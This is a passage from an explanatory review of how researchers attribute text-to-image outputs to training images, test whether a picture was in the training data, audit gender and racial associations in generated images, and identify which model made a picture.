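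| Method | Uses the model | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | no | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution | no | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| TRAK | yes | 5.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| D-TRAK | yes | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |

Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution scores close to the best gradient method here and far above ordinary similarity. But all the scores are low, and even D-TRAK does worse than the mediocre method 2 in the example above. Random differences between training runs account for some of the shortfall, although averaging three models per half reduces their effect.

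In a second test, Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 top-ranked images for each of 60 generated pictures and retrained the model. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel change was 8.4 with their method, 7.7 with D-TRAK and 6.7 with CLIP similarity. When they measured the change in content with CLIP, D-TRAK did slightly better than their method. A thousand images is a fifth of CIFAR-2, so the test measures the influence of broad groups better than that of individual sources.

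The method gives the same answer for every model trained on the same images, so it can't detect that one particular model learned little from some of them. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a principled guess about how the training data might have influenced the picture. They chose the patch sizes and other settings that gave the best linear datamodeling scores, which required retrained models to compute. Someone with only the pictures and the training set would have to hope that the same settings worked for them.

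### Attribution with the model

Someone who has the weights as well as the training set can make the model forget the generated picture and see what else it forgets. This is the idea behind attribution by unlearning, which Wang and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They adjust the weights to raise the model's error on the generated picture, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The score of a training image is then

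error after unlearning − error before unlearning.

The images on which the model gets worse are supposed to be the influential ones. But the method measures how forgetting the generated picture affects the training images, while the original question was how removing a training image affects the generated picture. Serrà and colleagues, whose method also uses unlearning, write that this doesn't establish a causal relation from one to the other, though earlier experiments found a significant correlation. The real evidence therefore comes from the retraining tests.

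Unlearning is also slow. With 100,000 training images, it takes 2.28 hours to attribute one picture that took 21.5 seconds to generate. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to imitate unlearning's rankings, using about 5,000 generated pictures with 10,000 candidate images for each. The network takes 18.7 milliseconds to attribute a picture. When they removed the 4,000 images it ranked highest and retrained the generator, CLIP similarity fell to 0.61, close to the 0.58 for unlearning.

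Wang and colleagues also applied the fast version to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Retraining this model was impractical, so they tested only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one on 100,000 candidates picked out by an ordinary similarity search. The result is evidence that the fast method imitates the slow one, but little evidence that either finds the images that influenced Stable Diffusion. The fast method also learns only to rank the training images, so it puts some image first even when the generated picture can't be attributed to any. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not show whether the influence is concentrated in a few images or spread over many.

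Serrà and colleagues' version, from May 2026, keeps training on the original data while it unlearns the picture, and stops once the error on the picture is almost as high as an untrained network's. It then compares the error on each training image before and after unlearning, using the same noise both times because different noise can change the error more than the unlearning does.

In September, Liu and colleagues returned to gradients, but used them to estimate how much the score function around the generated picture would change if a training image were missing. The score function determines what a diffusion model generates, so this is closer to the original question than a change in error. They also trained a fast version that uses the model's activations and can attribute a picture in less time than the model takes to generate it.

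To compare the methods, they took the top 2 percent of training images for each of a fixed set of generated pictures, removed them all at once, retrained the model and regenerated the pictures. The table shows how reliably these pictures differed from the ones generated after removing the same number of random images. A score of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 paintings | MS-COCO photographs |
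|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Serrà and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Liu and colleagues, fast version | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The newer methods clearly beat resemblance on the first two sets. Their lead is much smaller on MS-COCO, the only set with written captions, which makes it the closest to a commercial generator. The test also removes the images selected for many pictures at once, so a picture may change because of the removal of images selected for another picture.

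### Attributing part of a picture

A single ranking of training images can hide differences in what each one contributed. For a watercolour of a dog, some images may have supplied the dog and others the style. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (October 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to separate these contributions by following the model's activations during denoising.

The method runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, with two descriptions that differ in one factor, such as "red" and "blue". Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the network's response to that factor, here colour. The response's changes in strength and direction from step to step form a trajectory. The method records this trajectory for the generated picture and for each training image, then ranks the training images by how closely their trajectories match that of the generated picture.

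In a simple test, researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles, which it had never seen. When they ranked the training images by shape, the top image had the right shape 91 percent of the time, and ranking by colour was equally accurate for colour. D-TRAK, which produces only one ranking, nearly always put an image with the right colour first, but never one with the right shape. Real art was harder to trace. For pictures that combined an object with one of five painting styles, the top image had the right style in 90 percent of cases but the right object in only 30 percent.

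In these tests, a training image counts as correct if it shares the relevant feature with the generated picture. A blue triangle would count as a source of the triangular shape even if the model could have learned the shape just as well from other triangles. The results are good evidence that activations carry separate information about shape, colour and style. They are weaker evidence about which training images influenced the output, because the main experiments don't retrain the model without those images.

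### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

A photographer who suspects a company of using a picture has the picture but not the model or the training data. A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular image. This is a narrower question than attribution, since a training image may have no noticeable effect on a given output.

Bohacek and Farid (2025), in *GenAI Confessions*, designed a test for whether a model trained on a given image that needs only query access. Many services can generate a new image from an uploaded one and a caption, with a strength setting that controls how far the result may depart from the original. They found that the results tend to stay closer to the original if the model trained on it. At each of several strengths, they generate ten images and record the distance from the upload to the closest one. A simple statistical model then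 uses these distances to classify the upload as part of the training data or not.

To check this, they photographed 100 pairs of similar street scenes in the San Francisco area and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on one picture from each pair. The test classified 85 percent of the pictures correctly. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of unused pictures, it identified 74 percent of the used ones. On 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to have memorised, accuracy was 93 percent. They saw the same tendency in Midjourney 6 with ten apparently memorised images, but could not classify single pictures because Midjourney's strength setting works differently.

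These conditions are favourable, because a model that has just had extra training on 100 photographs will remember them better than one trained on them among billions, and memorised images are exceptional by definition. In the test on memorised images, the comparison pictures not used in training came from other image generators, so the test may partly have measured the ability to distinguish real pictures from generated ones.

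Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that tests based on altering the image work on data from a model's extra training but do much worse on data from its main training run. They also criticise studies that take the training images and the unused images from different collections, because a test can then succeed by recognising the collection.

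Qi and colleagues' own test changes the caption instead of the picture. A language model rewrites the caption many times, varying the wording, style or some of the content, and the image generator draws each version. If the generator has linked a range of similar descriptions to one training image, some of the results should still resemble that image. Qi and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion, this worked better than earlier tests when the used and unused pictures came from the same kind of source. They also tried it on closed systems from OpenAI and Google, where the answers are harder to check. An outsider can be sure that a model did not train on a photograph taken after its release, but can rarely be sure that it did train on a particular photograph. New photographs may also differ from old ones in ways that make the test look better than it is.

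### Pictures that the model reproduces

The outputs are most informative when a model reproduces part of its training data. Earlier researchers usually found such cases by starting from the training set. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for example, generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the most frequently duplicated images and identified 109 copies.

Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, needed far fewer pictures and no access to the training set. They guessed that the training data included many pictures from online shops. Print-on-demand shops often place different designs on the same photograph of a T-shirt, rug or phone case. A model may memorise the unchanged part of the photograph, such as the person wearing the shirt or the room around the rug, as a template.

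The researchers collected 108 product phrases and combined each with descriptions such as "Galaxy" or "Floral". They generated 25 to 50 pictures for each combination, using different seeds. They then masked the part with the design, looked for pictures in which the rest was nearly identical, and searched shopping sites for the original. From 11,400 pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, they identified 67 templates. Some of the templates contained real people, and the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face. Seventy volunteers compared generated pictures with the suspected originals, and their judgements generally supported the researchers' own.

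The evidence is strong because the matching details were not in the prompt. A prompt for a floral rug might easily produce a wooden floor, but if different seeds keep producing the same lamp, chair and window as an existing photograph, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the match identifies only the content of a training image, not the particular file, because shops share templates and the model could have learned the room from any of hundreds of listings.

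Often the copying is only partial. In one generated picture, Yarkoni and colleagues recognised a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. They could trace some pictures to two or three sources, and suspect that others blend smaller pieces from many more. To check that models do this, they trained Stable Diffusion further on a few product photographs of mugs. The model made mixtures from both crudely edited and more realistic photographs, but exact copies only from the crudely edited ones. Backgrounds from the mug photographs also appeared when they asked for a tea cup, so a recognisable background need not come from pictures of the object in the prompt.

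The researchers tried phrases that had worked on the older model on three later ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, and found weaker traces of training images. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, no longer reproduced a beach towel advertisement but still generated a person in the same pose. The researchers could recognise the pose only because they already knew the original. Failing to find copies is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

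### When the training data are secret

Most companies with commercial generators keep their training data secret, which leaves attribution methods with no images to rank. An outsider could instead run Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution on a public collection such as LAION, but it would identify likely sources even if the model was not trained on any of those images. This happens because, for each patch of the generated image, the weights assigned to patches from the collection always add up to 1, however poor the matches are.

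A reproduced image can still show that some version of it was in the training data. The evidence is strongest if the original is older than the model, and if the matching details recur with different seeds even though the prompt did not contain them. A distinctive fragment, such as the remains of a stock agency's watermark, can be enough. The investigator also has to rule out sources other than training. ChatGPT's image system, for example, can search the web before it generates an image, so a copied photograph might come from the search.

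For pictures that the model doesn't reproduce, a collection offers more evidence than a single image. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a photographer who tested 1,000 pictures that a company had never used would get about ten positive results. A better test would compare published photographs with similar ones from the same shoots that never left the photographer's computer. If the generator consistently stays closer to the published ones, it has probably trained on at least some of them. This test requires a service with a suitable strength setting, and it doesn't show which photographs the company used.

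None of this shows how much an ordinary new picture owes to any particular training image. For the generated doctor at a desk, an outsider might be able to show that the model had trained on a certain photograph of a doctor, but not that the generated doctor would have been a woman if that photograph had been left out. The company could investigate that with its own model and data, and the fast methods would let it rank the training images by influence for every picture it sells, using little computation. Liu and colleagues caution that such scores do not by themselves establish copying or a right to payment. The company would also need to check the ranking by retraining the model, which Wang and colleagues found too computationally demanding for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

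## Measuring associations by generating many images

An association is a property of the generated images, so anyone with query access can measure it by sending a prompt many times and counting the results. For example, an outsider can find out how often the system draws doctors as men, even if they can't tell which photographs made it draw a particular doctor as a man.

### Counting men at desks

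Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, set out a general version of the procedure, which they call Concept2Concept. The investigator picks a set of prompts and generates K images from each. A detector, which is a separate model that recognises things in pictures, lists the concepts in every image, such as "man", "desk" or "stethoscope". The frequency of a concept c for a prompt t is

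P(c | t) = (number of images from t that contain c) / K.

Averaging a concept's frequency for each prompt over all the prompts gives its overall frequency, and counting pairs of concepts shows which ones tend to appear together. One test used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL to generate photos of young, middle-aged and old people jogging, sprinting or running. About 60 percent of the jogging pictures contained a woman, while about 80 percent of the running pictures contained a man, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

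Suppose someone generates 200 images of "a doctor at a desk" and the detector finds a man in 150 of them, or 75 percent. Another 200 images would give a slightly different figure. For a share p among n independent images, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which comes to 6 percentage points here. The investigator then changes "doctor" to "nurse", and the detector finds 40 men in 200 images, or 20 percent. The difference is 55 points, give or take 8, so the word clearly matters, at least for people at desks.

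Small samples provide little information about any single prompt. With 20 images, as in OpenAI's evaluation, the margin of error can reach 22 percentage points. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier audit with only 6 images per prompt, for which the margin can reach 40 points. That audit had 1,016 prompts, so it could still estimate an average over them. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried their method on ChatGPT with ten pictures of "a person with a disability". Even an object that appeared in all ten might appear in only 70 percent of ChatGPT's pictures for that prompt.

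### When the detector makes mistakes

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. Suppose the detector also mistakes 10 percent of men for women and 10 percent of women for men. Then

measured share of men = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − 0.1) / 0.8.

| | Measured | Corrected | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
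| Men among the doctors | 75% | 81% | ±7.5 points |
| Men among the nurses | 20% | 12.5% | ±7 points |
| Difference | 55 points | 69 points | ±10 points |

Generating more pictures doesn't solve this problem. With 20,000 doctors, the measured share would be 75 percent with a margin of error of 0.6 points, while the true share would still be 81 percent. The distortion is worst for rare concepts. If the system drew every doctor as a man, this detector would still classify 10 percent of them as women.

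The correction also depends on which kind of error the detector makes. If it mistook 10 percent of women for men but never made the opposite mistake, the true share of male doctors would be 72 percent. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) offers such a correction, called CLEAM, which uses the detector's known accuracy to estimate the true share and a range around it.

Researchers need pictures with reliable labels to measure a detector's accuracy. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test on 1,832 generated faces. Two common detectors, FairFace and CLIP, labelled race correctly 95 to 96 percent of the time and gender more than 99 percent of the time. A third, DeepFace, was correct 88 percent of the time for race and 93 percent for gender.

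Many audits check much less. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 images of people at work, compared DeepFace's gender labels with one author's on 50 images, and 48 matched. With a sample that small, the error rate could be from about 1 to 13 percent. The main result, that 76.4 percent of the people were men, still holds, because DeepFace would have had to mistake more than half of the women for men to get that figure from an even split. The results for single occupations are less certain, and in 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model, the split was too close to even to show whether men or women were more common.

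The correct label for a generated image is not always clear. A generated face does not belong to a real person, so the only gender it can have is the one people perceive, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out. The same goes for race. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify faces by race, and two members of the team independently labelled 300 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people scored 0.79 with each other and an average of 0.72 with Gemini. Agreement among all three was only 0.46 for the Hispanic category, so any figure for Hispanic faces depends heavily on the labeller.

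Errors that follow a stereotype are more troublesome than random ones. A detector trained on similar web pictures may share the generator's associations and, for example, be more likely to label a figure in a white coat as a man. It would then exaggerate the link the investigator wants to measure. Error rates can differ between groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a set of classifiers for attractiveness mislabeled 23 percent of female faces and 9 percent of male ones.

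A detector can even show the opposite trend from the one human raters see. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of real people with faces from 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, which were asked for people in various occupations without any mention of looks. On three automated measures of attractiveness, Midjourney's faces scored higher than the photographs, but their lead shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.77 in version 7 and 0.36 in version 8. In human ratings, the lead grew from 0.97 points on a seven-point scale to 1.57 and then 1.62. The automated measures were trained on real photographs and may miss whatever people find appealing in newer synthetic faces, though Alvero and colleagues did not test that explanation.

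They also worried that the automated measures might be biased towards white faces, so they applied them to the photographs too. On one measure, white faces outscored Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations among the photographs and by 0.61 among the generated faces. A constant bias can't explain the wider gap among the generated faces, but a bias that is stronger for generated faces could, and the Midjourney result shows that these measures respond differently to photographs and generated images. Still, the other two measures also showed a wider gap among the generated faces. Human raters are the better check when the budget allows.

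### Two tests from 2023

Counting people requires a category that a detector can recognise, but some associations are vaguer, such as a link between insects and unpleasantness. To measure these, *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the implicit association test from psychology, in which people sort words and pictures into categories by pressing keys as fast as they can. If they are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists take this as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness.

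An image generator has no comparable reaction time, so the Text-to-Image Association Test uses resemblance instead. To test whether a model links science with men, the researchers generate pictures of "a person studying science", then replace "person" with words such as "man" or "boy", and with words such as "woman" or "girl". CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers. The association score of a neutral picture x is

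mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b),

where a runs over the male pictures, b runs over the female ones, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. If a neutral picture averages 0.80 with the male pictures and 0.74 with the female ones, its score is 0.06. The researchers do the same for the arts and subtract the average score for arts from the one for science. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives the effect size d, and 0.8 or more counts as large. To check that a difference isn't due to chance, they shuffle the pictures between the two subjects 1,000 times and record how often the shuffled groups differ by more. That fraction is the p-value.

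These were the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten images per prompt. A positive d links the first concept with the first attribute.

| Concepts | Attributes | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
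| light skin, dark skin | pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| straight, gay | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Judaism, Christianity | pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| science, arts | male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| careers, family | male, female | 0.64 | below 0.001 |

The strong link between dark skin and pleasantness is contrary to the usual result in people. It may be real, but the test compares whole pictures, and adding a pleasant word to a prompt could change the light or the colours as well as the person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add its own biases.

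They also asked three students to judge 20 neutral pictures for each of eight concepts. Overall, the students' judgments agreed moderately with the test. However, the test had found a clear effect only for careers and family, while the students saw a wider gap between science and arts. The students matched 75 percent of the science pictures and 30 percent of the arts pictures with men, compared with 75 percent for careers and 40 percent for family. With so few pictures, the mismatch could be due to chance, but it is a reason to be careful with a score that no viewer could check by looking at the pictures.

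The other test, which Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) present in *TIBET*, can start from any prompt. A language model, GPT-3.5, suggests ways in which the pictures might be biased, such as gender, age or culture, and writes counterfactual prompts for each, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The image generator draws 48 pictures for every prompt, and a model that answers questions about pictures lists what they contain. The similarity between the original pictures and a counterfactual set is

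CAS = Σ min(original count, counterfactual count) / Σ max(original count, counterfactual count),

where the sums run over all the concepts. CAS stands for Concept Association Score.

Suppose the 48 pictures of "a doctor" contain 40 men, 8 women and 44 white coats. The pictures of male doctors contain 48 men and 45 coats, and the pictures of female doctors contain 48 women and 43 coats. The score is then (40 + 0 + 44) / (48 + 8 + 45) = 0.83 for the male version and (0 + 8 + 43) / (40 + 48 + 44) = 0.39 for the female one. If the scores were equal, the original prompt would not be biased towards either gender. TIBET summarises the imbalance as the scores' average distance from their mean, scaled to a maximum of 1, which is 0.45 in this example.

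Across 11 occupations, the average score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.56 with the male version and 0.44 with the female one. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the averages were 0.52 and 0.48. The method can also show how two biases interact. For example, specifying that a pharmacist was in Asia or Europe changed the proportion of men.

Chinchure and colleagues estimated that the question-answering model was wrong 18 percent of the time. In a simulation, independent errors at that rate changed the similarity scores by only 4.7 percent and the measure of imbalance by 13.1 percent. This is reassuring about random errors, but systematic ones, such as consistently mistaking short-haired women for men, would distort the measurements more.

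### Concepts nobody thought to look for

An auditor who counts only men and women in pictures of doctors will miss other patterns, such as every doctor wearing glasses. TIBET uses a language model to list the possible biases, but this only partly solves the problem. GPT-3.5's list included 87 percent of the social biases, such as gender and ethnicity, that people thought might affect the pictures for a prompt, but only 54 percent of all the biases they chose. The true coverage may be lower, because people chose from a list of ten instead of making their own suggestions.

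Concept2Concept records whatever the detector finds in the generated pictures. For "a person with a disability", nearly every picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained a wheelchair, which matched what a focus group had observed in an earlier study. For "a person with a limb difference", the detector often found shorts together with a "stick". The sticks looked like branches, and Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that they may be badly drawn crutches.

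They also examined a public collection of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from the names of standard object categories. "Dreadlocks" often appeared together with "beanie", "mask" and "ski". Following this up led them to several categories with the wrong content, which few people would have thought to look for. For "turnstile", the model had drawn a band called Turnstile, and for "redbone", a breed of hound, it had drawn people.

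The same method uncovered sexualised images of women and girls, including child sexual abuse material, in a collection of prompts and the pictures users preferred. In the examples the researchers traced, the prompts had not asked for this material. The creators took the collection offline.

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) studies generated images of objects, such as cars, instead of people. A vision-language model proposes attributes of these objects, and the researchers compare the objects a system draws when the prompt does and does not mention an age, gender or ethnic group.

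All these methods can find only concepts that the detector can name. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the same pictures of runners and joggers and got different lists. One had a fixed vocabulary and was of little use. Two others worked from identical captions and still identified different things in the pictures. The researchers preferred Florence-2 partly because it found the most distinct concepts, but a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. They also note that the method misses style, such as the look of a Van Gogh painting, because style isn't an object in the picture.

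Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, did not use a vocabulary. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection that the developers of all four models in the study had used for training, and had the models generate images from each caption. They then processed the real and generated images with DINOv2, a network that learned to represent images without labels, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its output down into 32,000 features, each of which ideally responds to one visual concept. Kong and colleagues had applied sparse autoencoders to a generator's own activations. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues analyzed only finished images, so their results concern associations and do not show how the generator represents them.

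For each concept, the researchers calculated

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images.

A δ of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. A concept counted as suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and as exaggerated if it was above 0.9, thresholds that correspond to a difference in activation of about 2.2 in either direction. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some of these blind spots appeared in all four models, and others in only one.

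This approach can find omissions that no one would have thought to check for, such as the missing white space. A person still has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it, and the method misses anything that DINOv2 or the autoencoder fails to capture. The comparison also needs suitable real images. For a commercial system with secret training data, an outsider could use another captioned collection, but a low δ might then mean only that the collection contained more bird feeders than the training data did.

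### Prompts nobody tried

An audit's result applies only to the prompts used, however many pictures the auditor collects. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on one word. In January 2026, Balestri gave two commercial systems four descriptions that seem interchangeable and generated 400 photorealistic pictures per description from each system. The table gives the share of pictures that DeepFace classified as men.

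| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

For GPT Image 1.5, the share of men differs by 72 points between "a human being" and "someone", with a margin of error of at most 5 points. Its average of 71 percent men does not describe the results for any of the four prompts well. An auditor who had tried only "someone" would have reported that the system mostly draws women.

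Concept2Concept measures this kind of variation by dividing the standard deviation of a concept's frequency across prompts by its average frequency. The result is 0.40 for men in the GPT Image 1.5 pictures and 0.06 for women in the Gemini pictures. Gemini's tendency to show women is therefore much more likely to hold for a fifth way of saying "a person", although, as with Moore's machines, a finite number of tests can't guarantee the result of the next one.

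Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that replacing words such as "sad" with near-synonyms barely changed the distributions of gender and race across eight models. Auditors have to try several wordings to find out whether wording matters in their case.

In Balestri's audit, DeepFace classified about 96 percent of the faces from each system as white. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black, so if the labels are right, Gemini's true rate of Black faces for these four prompts is probably below about 0.2 percent. The skin tone measurements are harder to interpret. Gemini's people had darker skin on average than the other system's, but they were also mostly women, and Balestri noticed that the systems often gave women blush and warm make-up, which the software would have measured as darker skin.

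Mucher and colleagues covered more ground in November 2026, with 100 images for each of 150 prompts from Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The prompts named an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore", and the researchers compared the results with the US census. Their measure was the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the images − share in the census|,

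summed over the racial groups. It is the fraction of pictures that would have to change group to match the census. The average was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. Some distance is inevitable with 100 images. A system that exactly matched the US population would typically score about 0.06 by chance, so these averages are far too high to be sampling noise.

Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 faces that Gemini classified as Black, or about 1 percent of its pictures. Wherever the census share of Black people was above 5 percent, the system's share was lower. Stable Diffusion generated many more Asian people than the census would suggest, for example as chief executives, though Mucher and colleagues note that its output looks less unusual when compared with the world population. The 1 percent figure measures the system's output under these prompts, but whether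 it is too low depends on the benchmark, which people have to choose on other grounds.

Every prompt in this audit also specified a plain frontal portrait in the style of an ID photo, to make classification easier. This probably made the labels more reliable, but the audit does not show whether the system would draw the same kinds of people in a street scene or an advertisement.

### Where the association comes from

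The figure of 75 percent male doctors measures the output of the whole system. It doesn't show whether the association between doctors and men comes from the text encoder, the denoising network or a rewritten prompt, or what role the training data played. Generating more images of doctors makes the figure more precise but doesn't help choose between these explanations. Balestri suggests that "someone" has female associations in GPT Image 1.5's "latent space". The images are consistent with this, but they would look the same if a prompt rewriter tended to change "someone" to "a young woman".

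Changes between versions are also hard to explain. Alvero and colleagues write that successive releases differ in training data, tuning, filtering and architecture all at once, so they can't tell from their audit which of these changed the faces.

Comparing two versions of a model that differ in only one respect is more informative. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a copy that had received extra training on human preferences. The concepts in the copy's pictures were closer to those in the real images, and the extra training is the obvious cause. The comparison used only pictures, but it depended on knowing how the developers had made the two versions.

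They also found that rare concepts in the real images tended to be the ones the models got most wrong. This suggests that the training data may be the cause, since a model has fewer chances to learn something rare. But this is only a correlation, and rare concepts might also be harder to draw or more likely to be missing from the captions. Testing the explanation would require retraining the model with more images of bird feeders.

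Some researchers have tried to separate the text encoder's effect from that of the rest of the model. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts for the same 200 concepts, such as "wedding" and "food", in ten languages. One model combined Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network with the language model Llama 2, which replaced the usual text encoder. They concluded that the text encoder is important to how a model depicts different cultures.

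For occupations, Wang and colleagues calculated association scores from CLIP's text embeddings as well as from the pictures. "Chef" was associated with women in the text embeddings but with men in the pictures. For most of the other occupations, the gender association was stronger in the pictures than in the text. The size of that increase is hard to interpret because text similarities and picture similarities aren't on the same scale. The reversal for chefs is better evidence that something after the text encoder contributed, although a single score may not capture all the information the denoising network uses from the text.

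In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) developed separate measures for the bias that the diffusion stage introduces and for the amplification between text and image. They found that diffusion itself adds to gender bias. To show this, they had to take measurements inside the models as well as count the men and women in the finished pictures.

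## What a model's recurring habits reveal about it

A prompt such as "a doctor at a desk" leaves out most details of the picture, such as the light, the camera angle and what is on the desk. Many systems repeatedly fill in these details the same way. An audit measures these tendencies one concept at a time. Together, they can be distinctive enough to identify a model, but it is less clear how much they reveal about how the model works.

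### Recognising a model by its pictures

Voting leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis's show users two pictures made from the same prompt and hide the models' names so that users judge only the pictures. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, found that the names are easy to recover. They collected 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis and generated 30 pictures per prompt with each of 22 models from eight companies.

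To identify an anonymous picture, they send its prompt to all 22 models and run the results through an image encoder such as CLIP's. For each model i, they average the lists of numbers e for its k pictures:

cᵢ = (eᵢ₁ + eᵢ₂ + … + eᵢₖ) / k.

They then attribute the anonymous picture to the model whose average is closest to the picture's own list. This was correct 91 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent with one reference picture per model and about 85 percent with five, which cost roughly $5.40 for each picture identified.

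The method works because a model's pictures for a given prompt resemble each other more than they resemble other models' pictures. A model's habits seem to depend heavily on the prompt. Naseh and colleagues trained a classifier on 44,000 pictures the same models had made from other prompts, and it identified the source of only 55 percent of the leaderboard pictures. An older technique, which looks for a noise pattern common to all of a generator's pictures, identified 24 percent. Models were easy to tell apart by their oil paintings and anime portraits, but not by their logos and city streets. The method made no mistakes on 30 prompts chosen because every model's pictures formed a separate cluster.

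Recognising a model is much harder without querying its rivals, because an investigator can then check only whether a picture is close enough to the model's average. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, this test caught at most 37 percent of the model's own pictures. Naseh and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 92.6 percent, but their error rates imply that only about one test picture in 22 came from that model, so always answering "no" would have scored about 95 percent.

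Naseh and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training data, architecture and size, but identification works whatever the cause. For example, a commercial system's pictures might be recognisable because its prompt rewriter repeatedly adds requests for warm light.

An image model can pick up habits from a language model used to train it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes training image models with a language model that criticises failed pictures and rewrites the prompts. When the style of the rewrites strongly influenced training, two runs with different random seeds produced models with different habits. One model put sunset skies in 25.9 percent of its test pictures, while the other did so in only 2.5 percent but often added scenic backgrounds. The sunsets came from the critic's wording, but someone who noticed them might look for their source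 in the training photographs.

### Putting the difference into words

A match with the nearest average doesn't tell anyone what is distinctive about a model. CompCon, a search program that Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues presented in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025), produces a description in words. It arranges two models' pictures for the same prompt in two rows, and a vision-language model lists features that are more common in the top row, such as flames. CLIP then measures the similarity s between the word "flames" and each model's pictures. A prompt counts as diverging if

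s(model 1) > t and s(model 1) − s(model 2) > δ,

where t and δ are thresholds that the researchers choose. The first condition means that model 1's pictures contain flames, and the second that model 2's contain clearly fewer.

Next, a language model describes what the diverging prompts have in common, and the program tests the description on further prompts that fit it. After several rounds, the program keeps the description whose prompts diverged most often. Dunlap and colleagues used this method to compare PixArt with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. PixArt tended to add flames to prompts about strong emotions, such as an enraged opera singer, and wet streets to prompts about sadness and solitude. SDXL-Lightning tended to add circular mandala designs to abstract prompts with cosmic themes.

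The program tests its descriptions on new prompts, so "flames for strong emotion" is a prediction that has held up, though keeping the best of several attempts probably inflates its success rate slightly. The paper calls these differences "representations", but it measures associations. The comparison also misses any habit the two models share.

### Could this model have made this picture?

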